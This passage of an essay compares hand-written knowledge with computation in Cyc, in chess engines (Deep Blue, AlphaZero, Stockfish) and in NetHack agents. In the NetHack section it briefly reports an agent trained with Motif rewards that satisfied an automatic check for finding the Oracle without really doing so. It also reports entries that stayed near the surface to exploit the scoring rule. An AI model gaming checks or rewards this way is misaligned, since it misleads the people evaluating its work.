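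Eight minutes per rule is suspiciously fast. Liu also reports that Lenat's team estimated about 80 minutes per rule, including the time to work out what to say and to test it. At that rate, 30 million rules would have taken 20,000 person-years, ten times the labor Cycorp reported. Other entries took far less time. In the 2000s, a specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour into a database on terrorism by filling in a form, though most were facts such as when a group was founded. A total that counts both kinds equally gives a poor idea of how much labor either took.

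Cyc could also generate assertions. The 1995 article counted hand-written axioms separately from the "millions more" that Cyc had inferred and stored, but later totals are rarely split this way. Lenat and Marcus say that people wrote tens of millions of assertions by hand, though they add that software tools sped up the work. If people wrote only 3 million of the 30 million, each of those cost about $67 instead of $6.70, and the rest cost almost nothing. Even $67 would be too high, because some of the $200 million paid for the 1,100 reasoners and for work on customers' projects.

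Lenat had warned against relying on the number of assertions. Cyc had about a thousand occupations. Instead of a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons", it needed only a thousand rules such as "Surgeons are doctors" and one general rule that unrelated occupations rarely overlap. Writing out the million rules would have made the cost per assertion much lower but the system worse.

### Lenat's forecasts

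The amount of hand-written knowledge Cyc needed before it could learn by reading matters most for judging how much labor can replace computation. Lenat gave several estimates of this amount over the years, and Liu documents most of them.

| Date of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, in about 150 person-years | By about 1990 the staff were encoding what encyclopedias leave out |
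| 1991 | Cyc learns more easily by reading than from staff by 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts | It had about 1 million hand-written axioms in 1995 |
| 1995 | Language understanding and machine learning make great progress within ten years | In 2006 a Cyc program translated English into CycL correctly about half the time |
| 2001 | With volunteers' help, Cyc reaches 100 million assertions by 2007, about what a typical person knows | It had about 15 million in 2015 |

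The 1985 plan was based on a measured rate of about one paragraph per person-day. That rate may have been accurate for encyclopedia articles, but they turned out to be the wrong material because they leave out what everyone already knows. The team also rewrote much of the knowledge base around 1990, when its original format proved too limited to express statements about beliefs or about other statements.

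By 2005 Lenat was more cautious. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reports that he still hoped Cyc would eventually read unassisted, but thought it could take another two decades before a much larger Cyc supported countless software applications. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he spoke of the "doneness of Cyc," meaning that most of what was left to add belonged to specialties such as finance and oncology. But Cyc was still not learning on its own, and in 2023 people were still checking every new axiom by hand.

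### Why Cyc did not learn to read

One explanation is that 2,000 person-years wasn't enough. Around 1990 Lenat's team thought that a million assertions covered 0.1% of common sense and that Cyc would need 10% to 50% before it could learn by reading. By that estimate, it needed at least 100 million assertions, and its 30 million cover only 3%. At Cyc's average rate, the missing 70 million would take another 4,700 person-years and about $470 million. But Lenat's other thresholds were much lower, and Cyc passed a million assertions by 1995 and 10 million by 2015 without the effects he predicted.

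Hiring faster wouldn't necessarily have helped. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cycorp's experiments with larger teams generally lowered total output, because the work became less coherent and the chains of command grew longer.

Slow inference is a weaker explanation. It was a serious obstacle for years, but the specialized reasoners largely overcame it. By 2023 Cyc often built hundred-step arguments in seconds, yet it still couldn't read well enough to teach itself.

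Liu puts more weight on the representation. To learn from a text, Cyc had to translate it into CycL, and he suspects that translating sentences into any logical language loses much of what they convey. In four decades of publications, he found only four examples of English sentences translated into CycL, all simple, including "Bill Clinton sleeps." Lenat and Marcus argue that a sufficiently expressive logic can represent nearly anything people say, though they allow that even English may not be able to express how to use a can opener.

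Common sense may also be impossible to cover with any set of rules, however good the notation. R1's builders could list 420 parts with eight properties each, but nobody has such a list for everyday life. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting, because its builders had entered the fact that bronze stays bronze when it melts but had not thought to add that statues need their shape. They could fix that with one more assertion, but only after somebody had noticed the mistake. Lenat handled exceptions with defaults and contexts, which work neatly once someone has written the exceptions in but don't reveal the ones nobody has thought of.

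These last two explanations fit the record best, I would say, if they didn't both lack a direct test.

 Cycorp never published the kind of error analysis that would separate a poor notation from a subject too large for rules.

### Lenat's defense and Cycorp's customers

Lenat never accepted that the approach had failed. In the 2023 paper, which appeared shortly before his death, he and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, argued that language models produce plausible text without being reliably correct. In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Cyc can show every step behind an answer and the source of every assertion it used. Chatbots are much better than they were in early 2023, so the examples are dated, but the argument for reasoning that people can check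 doesn't depend on them.

Lenat and Marcus also concede that Cyc's grasp of language was "certainly not as good as" that of ChatGPT or Google's Bard, which could both chat about almost anything. Lenat had wanted to write common sense by hand because he thought programs couldn't get far with language until they had it. The chatbots got further than Cyc by training on text, without any hand-written common sense. Lenat and Marcus would reply that the chatbots were mostly remembering and not understanding, but that is a narrower claim than Lenat's original one.

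They proposed combining Cyc with a language model. Cyc could check the model's statements, or generate millions of common-sense statements to train it on. The model could draft translations into CycL for Cyc to correct. They had asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked right at first glance, but it had the date touching the object. They thought even a garbled draft might save work.

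Cycorp became an independent company in the mid-1990s, and by 2005 it was profitable and free of debt, with 54 employees besides Lenat. About half its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies, mostly for software that let users search several databases with one query. Lenat told MIT Technology Review that perhaps half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

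Later customers included banks looking for insider trading and the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. Lenat said that the clinic's project needed about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer its queries were already in the knowledge base. If so, Cyc was reusing earlier labor, which expert systems seldom did beyond their inference engines. But Liu found no evidence that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage over companies selling ordinary database and expert-system services, and some former employees suspected that much of what Cyc did for customers relied on solutions built by hand for each one.

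### No score to match

Every point on the curve in the first section represents a system of the same quality. Cyc used an unusually large amount of labor and little computation, but there is no measure of its quality with which to place it on the curve. Marcus himself and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do, and Liu later found no results on public benchmarks. Cyc's $200 million is also not directly comparable to the cost of training a language model, because the two sums paid for different things.

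With Cyc's design, 2,000 person-years of labor did not produce a program that could learn by reading, the standard Lenat had set. It is unknown whether 7,000 would have, or how much computation could replace the labor behind what Cyc did achieve. The Cleveland Clinic's patient searches were a good opportunity to measure that computation, because another team could have built a learned system for the same queries and compared its errors, labor hours and computing bill with Cyc's.

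## Chess programs: from hand-tuned evaluation to learned evaluation

Chess avoids the measurement problem that makes Cyc hard to judge. The rules never change, programs can play each other thousands of times, and the results go onto one scale, the Elo rating. If one player is rated d points above another, its expected score per game (a win counts 1 and a draw ½) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Ratings from games among programs don't exactly match ratings from games among people, and frequent draws between strong programs shrink the rating differences. But we can still use the scale to ask how much labor and computation a given strength required.

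### Search and evaluation

Most chess programs follow a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon set out in 1949. The program tries each of its possible moves, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, producing a tree of positions. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches. It then works backward, assuming that it will choose the highest-scoring move on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring move on theirs. This procedure is called minimax.

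With unlimited computation, a chess program could search every line of play to the end of the game, scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It would need no chess knowledge beyond the rules. No computer can search that far, so the program stops after some number of moves and uses an evaluation function to estimate who is ahead, in place of the remaining search.

This example uses an invented evaluation with three terms, measured in pawns. White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on b8 and pawns on a6, a7, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn.

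| Term | White | Black | Effect on White's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material (pawn 1, knight 3, rook 5) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mobility (0.1 per square the rook or knight can reach) | 12 squares | 2 squares | +1.0 |
| Doubled pawns (0.5 penalty for each extra pawn on a file) | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Total | | | +1.5 |

The function scores White as ahead by a pawn and a half, but White can checkmate immediately by moving the rook to d8, because Black's pawns block the king's escape. A programmer can fix the mistake with labor, by adding a fourth term for kings trapped on the back row, or with computation, by having the program search one move further.

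Hand-written rules can also reduce the computation that search needs. Alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as the program finds one reply that refutes it. If one reply wins the queen, for example, the program doesn't need to examine the others. When the program examines the best moves first, pruning lets it search about twice as deep with the same computation. Quiescence search follows captures past the normal depth so that the program doesn't count pieces halfway through an exchange. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early measurement in which a program with this rule played as well as one without it that searched four moves deeper, counting each side's moves separately. The rule makes the program examine two to four times as many positions, while searching four moves deeper can require examining a thousand times as many. By these figures, a short piece of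 hand-written code reduced computation by a factor of at least 250.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, ran on 30 processors that controlled 480 chess chips. Hsu, who designed the chips, says that each could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second and that the whole system sustained about 200 million. The processors searched the first eight moves of the tree in software, and the chips searched the last four and ran the quiescence search. Along forcing lines, such as a series of checks, the software looked about 40 moves ahead.

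The evaluation function was built into the chips and split into two parts, because a full evaluation of every position would have been too slow. The fast part took a single clock cycle and covered large, simple terms, such as the value of each piece on its square. The slow part took 11 cycles and scanned the board column by column for features such as pinned pieces, trapped pieces, control of squares and weak pawns. The circuits contained detailed chess knowledge, including about king safety. Before the king had castled, the chip calculated three scores, one for castling on each side and one for staying in the center. Each score took into account the attacking pieces and the soundness of the king's shelter. The chip then combined the three scores with weights that depended on how easy castling would be.

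Deep Blue's speed was not enough to beat Kasparov in their first match, in 1996. They were level after four games, but Kasparov worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu's team responded by putting as much chess knowledge as possible onto the new chip, and made speed the second priority. More work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team spent that effort on chess knowledge. They also made the weight of each feature adjustable from software, and changed some weights between games in the 1997 match. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped with the evaluation, and other grandmasters played practice games against a smaller version of the machine.

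Early in 1997, a hardware bug allowed the team to test how much this knowledge helped. The bug slowed a single chip to about the speed of the fastest commercial chess program on a PC, but the chip still won all ten games against two of the leading programs. Hsu concludes, with about 95% confidence, that it was at least 200 Elo points stronger than they were. The two sides examined about the same number of positions per second, but the chip's extra knowledge required more computation for each position. By Hsu's figures, an ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position.

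Deep Blue combined extensive hand-built knowledge with heavy computation. It examined 200 million positions a second, using the equivalent of 40,000 instructions for each. That is 8 trillion instructions a second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ over a three-minute move. R1 and Cyc needed little computation because hand-written knowledge spared them most of the search. Deep Blue still had to search billions of positions to choose a move, because its rules only judged how good a position was. Sutton treats the 1997 match as a win for massive search, which it was, but Deep Blue had also used massive search in the match it lost.

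### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, replaced the hand-written evaluation with a neural network, a mathematical function whose many numerical weights are set by training. The network takes in a board position and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move, and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned by playing against itself, starting from random weights:

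1. From the current position the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves, preferring moves that the network thinks likely, that have scored well so far and that it has seldom tried.
2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that value into every position along the line.
3. The program picks its move in proportion to how often the simulations chose each one. These proportions are called π.
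4. When the game ends, the program records the result z as −1, 0 or 1.
5. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the side to move went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term pushes the network's initial move prediction toward the choice made after searching, so the next search starts from better predictions. The last term keeps the weights small.

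AlphaZero's designers still supplied some knowledge of chess. They gave it the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves and recognize the end of a game. They arranged the input as 8 × 8 grids to match the board, and encoded castling rights, repetitions and the count of moves without progress. They also set a maximum game length and scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. They did not specify the relative values of the pieces. A plain list of possible moves worked almost as well as the grid encoding, though it slowed training slightly.

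*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the later journal version by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes the hardware used to train AlphaZero. DeepMind generated games on 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, and trained on those games with 16 second-generation TPUs. Training for chess took about nine hours and, according to the 2017 paper, 44 million games. In games at one second per move, AlphaZero was already ahead of Stockfish, the open-source program that had won the 2016 computer championship, after four hours of training.

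The same method learned Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning programs for games, reports that no scientist had found a successful hand-written evaluation for Go. Human labor had been an alternative to computation in chess, but no amount anyone had tried was enough for Go, which fits the view that hand-built knowledge sometimes reaches a limit.

### Two matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero won 28 games of the first 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions. Pineta's *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)* reprints a comment that Tord Romstad, one of the program's original developers, gave to Chess.com. He pointed out that each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its code for deciding when to think longer, which had taken a lot of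 work to develop. He also said that the version was a year old and ran with far more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested. chess24 adds that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already examined.

DeepMind addressed most of these problems in the 2018 paper. The match had 1,000 games, and each side got three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish ran with its championship settings, including 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions and tables of perfect endgame play. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It scored 57.5%, which is a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half the earlier one. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

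The two programs still ran on very different machines. Silver and colleagues stress that AlphaZero examined only 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and call its search more humanlike. But AlphaZero did far more computation per position. If its network was the size of the smaller one in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program it grew out of, each evaluation took about 3 billion FLOP, so AlphaZero did about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Stockfish's 44 cores each ran at 2.2 billion cycles a second, or about 10¹¹ in total, which is about 1,600 per position. A core can do several operations per cycle, but even at ten per cycle AlphaZero did nearly 200 times as much arithmetic. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, and by the same estimate it still did more arithmetic. The match shows that a learned evaluation could beat a hand-written one, but not that it was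 better for the same amount of computation.

### Stockfish's volunteers and their test games

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was a longer version of the three-term example. Silver and colleagues list features such as mobility, trapped pieces, king safety and having both bishops. Stockfish multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results. Developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

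Stockfish's developers could test whether a new evaluation term helped instead of relying on their judgment. A system called Fishtest sends proposed changes to volunteers' computers, which play the new version against the old one. Each test needs many games because most changes have tiny effects. An improvement of 2 Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.3%, which is too small to detect in a hundred games. According to Stockfish's release notes, Fishtest could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores by the time of Stockfish 16.

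The hand-written program Stockfish stayed competitive after AlphaZero. *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* covers a 2019 championship match in which Stockfish beat AllieStein, a neural-network program, by 14 wins to 5 with 81 draws.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to their program. This type of network, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), had first appeared in programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Its inputs describe where the pieces are. A typical move changes only a few of them, so the program can keep the sums from the network's first layer and add or subtract a few numbers instead of recalculating everything. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

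Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game test of the neural network against the hand-written evaluation. The network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, scoring 63.0% for a lead of 93 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 2. A second test of 40,000 games, using eight search threads, gave a lead of 89 points. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* notes that the program examined only about half as many positions per second with the network. The network's better evaluation of each position more than made up for the reduced search.

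For comparison, Stockfish gained an average of about 80 Elo points a year over the five years to 2021, including the first gains from the network, according to its notes for version 14. Adding the network had delivered roughly a year's worth of improvement in a single change. The older hand-built knowledge probably contributed to that gain, because the developers trained the network on scores from moderate-depth searches of millions of positions, and until then Stockfish's searches had relied on the hand-written evaluation.

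For a while Stockfish used both evaluations. The network judged positions where material was fairly even, and the hand-written evaluation handled lopsided ones. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that this made the program up to 10% faster and gained 20 rating points. In August 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation from the code. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, says it was about 250 points weaker by then. Nobody had much reason to improve it after 2020, so that gap is weak evidence of how far hand-tuning could have gone. Version 16.1 was the first release without the hand-written evaluation, and a second, smaller network took over the easily decided positions.

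Hand-chosen features have since returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added inputs that record which pieces are under threat, after what its developers call a massive community effort. They measured a gain of up to 46 points over version 17. Stockfish 19, the current version, removed redundant threat inputs, added inputs for pairs of pawns, and gained up to another 44 points. The network could in principle work out threats from the positions of the pieces, but a network small enough to be fast has little capacity for that. People choose the features, as Quinlan did for his chess endgames, and training determines how much each one counts.

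### Why people still write the search

Stockfish uses a learned evaluation, but its alpha-beta search still relies on hand-written rules, including rules for which moves to examine first and which to examine less deeply. The main reason seems to be speed. Version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. A rule that decides whether to skip a move may take only a few instructions, while running a network at every position would take far longer. AlphaZero used a network to guide its search, but it ran on specialized chips and searched a thousandth as many positions.

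Training could also improve less of the search than of the evaluation. The rules of chess give the legal moves exactly, and alpha-beta pruning provably doesn't change the search's result, so training could not improve on either. Other parts of the search are guesses. For example, Stockfish searches less deeply after moves that look unpromising, which can make it miss a winning move. Developers can easily keep improving such rules by hand because they can test them one at a time on Fishtest. People also designed the scheme by which Stockfish 18 uses patterns from its own search to adjust its evaluation during a game.

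Alpha-beta has a weakness when a network evaluates the positions. Silver and colleagues explain that minimax carries the largest error in a group of positions back to the top of the tree, while AlphaZero's averaging tends to cancel errors out. They used this to explain why earlier alpha-beta programs with networks had lost to faster programs with hand-written evaluations. Stockfish's later results suggest that the earlier programs lost mostly because their networks were slow.

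### Estimating labor and computation

None of these projects published its hours, and only parts of the computation are on record, so the figures below are rough. They rest on these assumptions:

- **Deep Blue.** Three main engineers (Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane) worked full time from the start of 1991 to May 1997, which is about 19 person-years. This leaves out the grandmasters, the earlier machines and IBM's general-purpose hardware.
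- **AlphaZero labor.** Each of the 13 authors spent between two months and a year on it, and the earlier work on Go counts separately.
- **AlphaZero training.** Each of the 5,000 TPUs ran 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds, the thinking time given in the 2017 paper, for nine hours. That makes 3.2 × 10¹² evaluations at 3 billion FLOP each. It also implies games of about 92 moves, counting both sides, which is plausible.
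- **Stockfish labor.** The volunteers' spare time added up to three to five full-time developers from 2008 onward. This is a guess.
- **Stockfish testing.** Fishtest kept 10,000 cores busy at 3 billion cycles a second, with one operation per cycle.

| System | Labor, person-years | Computation before play | Computation while playing, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | about 20 | small | 8 × 10¹² instructions |
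| Stockfish 8 (2016) | 24–40 | up to 10²¹ operations a year in testing | 10¹¹ cycles |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 2–13 | 10²² FLOP | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Stockfish 19 | 54–90 | as above, plus at least 10²¹ FLOP for training scores | depends on the user's computer |

The testing figure for Stockfish 8 is an upper limit, since Fishtest was smaller in its early years. Even so, hand-tuning at this level used a great deal of computation, because the developers wrote the rules but relied largely on computer testing to decide which ones to keep. Confirming the change to NNUE alone took around 6,000 core-hours, assuming games lasted 60 moves a side and both players used all their time. Ten years of testing at the full rate would use as much computation as AlphaZero's training.

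Deep Blue and Stockfish 8 show human labor replacing compute at run time. Stockfish 8 was almost certainly the stronger player, yet it did between a twentieth and an eightieth of Deep Blue's work per second, assuming one to four instructions per cycle. Its advantage came from two decades of improvements in search rules and tuning. Part of the gap in work per second comes from how Hsu counted Deep Blue's work, because a programmer writing for an ordinary computer would not have imitated his chip instruction by instruction.

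AlphaZero gives the clearest estimate of what it costs to match hand-built knowledge with computation. It reached Stockfish's level after four of its nine hours of training, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. At an assumed $2 per TPU-hour, the entire run would have cost $90,000, less than half the $200,000 used earlier for a person-year. That excludes failed experiments and the cost of inventing the method, but DeepMind could spread that cost over three games, while Stockfish's evaluation terms were useful only for chess.

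Stockfish took less computation to run than AlphaZero. By the estimates above, AlphaZero's match machine would have to play continuously for about 21 months to use as much computation as AlphaZero's training did. A thousand people analyzing their games on such machines would use that much in about 15 hours. Stockfish is free software for ordinary computers, so a small network suited it much better than a large one.

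The small network also relies on computation done by Leela Chess Zero, a separate open-source project whose program uses a large network, as AlphaZero does. Stockfish's developers now take the small network's training scores from Leela, and version 19 trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. If there were 300 billion positions and each took one pass through a network of AlphaZero's size, the scoring alone took about 10²¹ FLOP. If each score had needed an 800-position search, the total would approach 10²⁴. Counting only the small network's own training would leave out most of the computation behind its strength, just as counting only AlphaZero's nine hours of training leaves out the years of work on Go.

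## NetHack: hand-written programs against trained agents

In chess both players see the whole board, and a program can simulate any line of play before choosing a move, which helped learning methods win. NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, offers neither advantage. The player explores more than 50 levels full of monsters and traps, finds an amulet and carries it back to the surface. The computer generates new levels for each game, shows only the current one and hides the properties of many objects. A single death ends the game. People can need years to win it, usually with help from other players' guides.

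### Why trial and reward works badly here

AlphaZero learned chess by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that came before a high reward. AlphaZero got its reward after about 90 moves, but a winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of keypresses, and trained programs don't come close to winning. Researchers therefore usually reward increases in the game's own score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches deeper levels.

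Even these smaller rewards are hard to find by chance. Throwing a dagger takes three keypresses: one to throw, one to choose the dagger and one to set the direction. A program pressing the 113 available keys at random would make a particular throw about once in 1.4 million tries. If the program later starves, the training algorithm must also identify which of several thousand earlier keypresses was the mistake.

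### The 2021 contest

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted the NetHack Challenge in 2021 to compare hand-written and trained programs directly. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. Teams could build their entries by any method and use unlimited training compute. The organizers limited only the compute for running entries, giving each one four processor cores, 8 gigabytes of memory and one graphics processor (GPU). In the final round, each entry had a day to play 4,096 games, an average of about 21 seconds per game. The starting character varied between games among 13 roles, some much weaker than others. The organizers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score.

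The contest drew 483 entrants, and none of their programs won a game, so median score decided the ranking. The hand-written program AutoAscend came first with a median of 5,300, and hand-written programs also took second and third place. The best entry in the neural-network category, RAPH, had a median of roughly 1,800. RAPH was also largely hand-written, with rules that handled exploring, eating and equipment, and a trained network that took over only when a monster was near.

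AutoAscend was still a weak player by expert standards. NetHack players call anyone scoring under 2,000 points a beginner, and human games that end in a win average 6.98 million. AutoAscend's scores also varied a lot by role. *Katakomba* (2023), which sorts recorded games by character, gives median scores of about 11,400 for the Valkyrie, a strong fighter, and 2,550 for the Tourist.

The scoring rule rewarded caution as well as skill. Several entries stayed on the top level, where weak characters live longer, although nobody can win the game from there. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), AutoAscend also stayed on the top level until its character reached experience level 8, and then descended quickly.

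### What AutoAscend's programmers wrote

AutoAscend keeps a record of the game, including a map of every level visited, the items on each square, the age of each corpse and the contents of the character's bags. It uses this record to choose among its strategies. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) counts eleven of them. One strategy can interrupt another. For instance, the program stops exploring when a monster appears and stops fighting when the character needs emergency healing.

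The rules for eating are short, and the team found that they helped a lot, especially with characters that fight badly:

1. Eat fresh corpses that are safe to eat until full.
2. If there are none and the character is hungry, eat stored rations.
3. If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but wait at least 500 turns between prayers.

In a fight, the program scores 34 possible actions and takes the highest-scoring one. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth", a word that keeps some monsters away. Its damage calculations come from NetHack's source code and the players' wiki. It also uses shop prices to identify unknown items and solves the box-pushing puzzles on certain levels.

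Two developers, Michał and Maciej Sypetkowski, built AutoAscend. Neither they nor the organizers report how many hours they worked, but the contest lasted 144 days. If both had worked full time throughout, they would have spent about 0.8 person-years. This estimate excludes the work of the players who wrote the wiki, which the developers did not have to pay for.

The trained entries also took considerable labor. Team KakaoBrain, six of whose members co-wrote the report, came second in the neural category with a network trained from scratch. The team designed the network's inputs by hand, reorganized the keyboard into meaningful actions, and trained separate networks with special rewards for five difficult roles. According to the NetHack Challenge website, both winning symbolic teams had planned to enter the neural category but found that their hand-written methods scaled much better.

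### Training networks to copy AutoAscend

A network can also learn to imitate AutoAscend by training on its games to predict which key the program pressed in each situation. This avoids the problem of rare rewards, because every keypress is an example to copy.

For *Dungeons and Data* (2022), Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues recorded AutoAscend playing 109,545 games, with about 3.5 billion keypresses in total. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus recorded a similar number of games and labeled each keypress with the strategy behind it. Both groups then tested their networks on new games.

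| Player | Mean score, training on 1.5 billion frames (2022) | Mean score, training for 48 hours on one GPU (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained by imitation | 554 | 658 to 1,318 |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 868 | not tested |
| Best network trained by both | 1,282 | 1,551 |
| AutoAscend | 10,105 | 8,556 |

The best network reached 18% of AutoAscend's mean score, so copying the program's behavior did not reproduce its skill, at least with this much data and computation. Learning from an expert's decisions had worked much better in the soybean study, but each plant there needed only one diagnosis, while a NetHack game requires a long series of decisions that depend on one another.

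A typical AutoAscend game has about 27,500 keypresses, so a network that copied 99.9% of them correctly would still press about 27 wrong keys. Some of these errors would lead to situations AutoAscend never got into, where the network would have no example to follow. Reinforcement learning lets a network practice recovering from its own mistakes, which probably explains part of the gain from adding it.

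Much of the information AutoAscend uses to make decisions is also missing from the current screen. When the character is fainting, for example, a network can't determine whether to pray without a record of when the character last prayed. Piterbarg and colleagues found that scores fell sharply when they removed the part of their best imitation network that carried information across the whole game. The strategy labels raised the simpler network's mean score from 658 to 931 but lowered the score of a more powerful one from 1,318 to 1,151.

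### Language models at the keyboard

Large language models have an advantage over the 2021 networks because they have learned from text that probably includes NetHack guides. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on six games, found every model very far from solving NetHack, the hardest of the six. The benchmark takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that a character reached, and measures progress by how often human players who got that far went on to win, rather than by the game's score.

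Results have improved since then. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single game on BALROG's leaderboard scored 20.6%, played by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The paper's agent, built on GPT-5.6, keeps a complete log of play and searches it with code it writes. Its best first game scored 25.7%. When it played the same dungeon five times and kept its log between games, its best game scored 40.8%, but entrants in the NetHack Challenge could not replay a dungeon. These scores are also the best of several games. Over ten series of five games, the best game in each series averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for the same agent without the log.

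Hand-written code still helps the models a great deal. For *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues wrote 78 short programs, or skills, for common tasks such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. They compared models that chose among these skills with models that pressed individual keys. GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games with the skills and 3% without them. Its mean score was 1,279 with the skills and 233 without them.

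The skills also reduced running compute. Across 14 models, the average cost of a game fell from $4.35 to $0.59, because the skills let the model make one decision instead of many. AutoAscend is far cheaper. At an assumed $0.50 an hour, a day on the contest machine costs $12, or about 0.3 cents for each of 4,096 games.

Whether AutoAscend still leads depends on the measure. Its mean score of over 8,000 is far above GPT-5's 1,279, though Cupiał and colleagues used a different NetHack task with its own limits on game length. GPT-5 with skills seems to get deeper, reaching level 5.7 on average, compared with the 3.1 that Piterbarg and colleagues give for AutoAscend. AutoAscend has no published BALROG result, but the newest agents may well have passed it on that scale, which gives no credit for collecting points near the surface. AutoAscend's code is public, so it would be easy to check by running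 it under BALROG's rules. No hand-written program or trained agent has solved the game, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook with exercises on BALROG, still tells readers not to expect a high NetHack score.

### Compute, rewards or written guides

The trained entries may have lost because they used too little training compute. KakaoBrain trained each network for 10 billion steps at 100,000 steps a second on 16 GPUs, which takes about 28 hours. Its six networks would have needed about 2,700 GPU-hours, while AlphaZero's chess training took 45,000 hours on Google's specialized chips. The networks still had plenty of experience, because NetHack runs very fast. They took 60 billion steps in total, about 15 times the number of moves in AlphaZero's training games, but AlphaZero's search used far more computation on each position.

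Piterbarg and colleagues argue that scale alone won't close the gap between trained agents and hand-written programs. In their tests, scores leveled off near 1,000 as the number of recorded games approached 100,000, and a network with twice as many weights did worse. But every network trained for the same 48 hours on one GPU, even when it had more games to learn from, so the results are weak evidence about what a thousand times the computation would do. Nobody has published an attempt at that scale. GPT-5's results do show that a large amount of general training is not enough, since it scored lower with individual keys than the small imitation networks did, as far as the two tasks can be compared.

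Sparse reward made learning slower. In the experiments by Hambro and colleagues, some networks' scores stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, which the researchers link to discoveries such as praying when starving or kicking down locked doors. But sparse reward can't explain most of the gap, because networks trained by imitation avoid that problem and were still far behind. More frequent rewards can also teach the wrong thing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Motif, a method that used a language model's judgments of progress as extra rewards. The agent passed an automatic check for finding a character called the Oracle 40% of the time, which no earlier agent had come close to, but the agent's character was hallucinating and the check had accepted something that only looked like the Oracle.

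The written guides gave programmers an advantage. AutoAscend, which had rules about safe food, died of food poisoning in 60 of about 12,000 test games, compared with 239 and 672 for the two best fully trained entries. Another hand-written program had 630 such deaths, so the guides helped only when a programmer turned the right advice into working code.

GPT-5 can presumably explain a good deal of NetHack strategy, but it rarely got past the first few levels when it had to choose every keypress. It did much better once programmers had written routines to carry out its decisions. AutoAscend's lead therefore probably came less from the guides than from code that applied their advice consistently for thousands of turns and stored the information it needed to do so. Cupiał and colleagues found that such routines also help training. With the same number of training updates, language models that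 used them gained 7.2 times as much dungeon depth as models that pressed individual keys.

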